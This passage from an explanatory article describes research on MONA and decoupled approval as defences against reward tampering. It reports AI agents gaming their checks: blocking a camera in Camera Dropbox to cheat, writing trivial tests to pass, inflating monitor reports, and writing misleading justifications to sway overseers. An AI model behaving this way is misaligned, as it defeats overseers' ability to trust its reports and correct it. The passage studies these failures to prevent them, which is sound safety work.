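These results are early evidence from favourable conditions. The "overseer" giving approval was a program that had learned the task from secure rewards, so it was far better informed than a person would be. Each result averages only two training runs, although the rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs except under ordinary reward. In a second task, whose overseer also disapproved of tampering, agents trained on approval tampered in 1–3% of episodes with or without decoupling. The main worry with threat reports is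 that an AI could change its overseer's mind, which no agent in either task could do.

### Training the report and the closure separately

Later work has concentrated on the other half of the method, which is to maximise only the immediate score. Farquhar and colleagues call their version *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. It credits each step only with that step's own reward and the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer approves of.

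The monitor's first step is the report, and its second is the closure. Ordinary training credits a report of 0.20 with the reward from the closure it permits, so the monitor learns to inflate its reports. MONA rewards the report only for the overseers' judgement of it. Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical criterion for control incentives to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by writing a misleading justification that persuades the overseers. MONA also can't help if the harmful plan fits into one step, as it would if the gate closed the links automatically and the monitor were rewarded at once.

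Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same feedback. In the loan task, MONA's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information. In a programming task, a model wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. This resembles a gate because the model influences the standard it must meet. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and got higher measured rewards than MONA. But MONA's code was better on separate tests that the model had not written.

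The third setting is a grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera sees the box and ends the episode. The agent can earn more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

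Whether MONA removes the gain from inflated reports depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task, where the first model had steered a frozen model through its tone. When they based the approval of each summary on how well the frozen model's decision turned out, the cheating returned despite MONA. They describe this method as conceptually related to decoupled approval. Designers could make the same mistake with the monitor by simulating what a frozen copy would do after each report and using its total reward as the approval. If that reward undercounts lost trade, a report of 0.20 earns 7 units more approval than one of 0.12, so the gain returns. The overseers need to judge whether the evidence supports the report, without considering what the report makes possible.

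That restriction can keep an AI from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, because experts first took it for a blunder and an overseer wouldn't have approved it. A monitor trained this way would likewise struggle to learn to flag dangers its overseers couldn't recognise. In their grid world, rewarding the agent over more steps tended to improve its performance but made cheating more likely. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct.

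Perfect approval is also unrealistic. Heath replaced it with approval from simple classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is little evidence that learned approval is safe.

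Neither decoupled approval nor MONA controls behavior that comes from something other than the rewards in training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still pursue a multi-step plan because of its existing character. A capable monitor that read about the gate in its instructions could work out that a report of 0.20 would open it. A separate estimator that reads independently collected evidence would still stop that report from opening the gate, whatever the monitor had learned.
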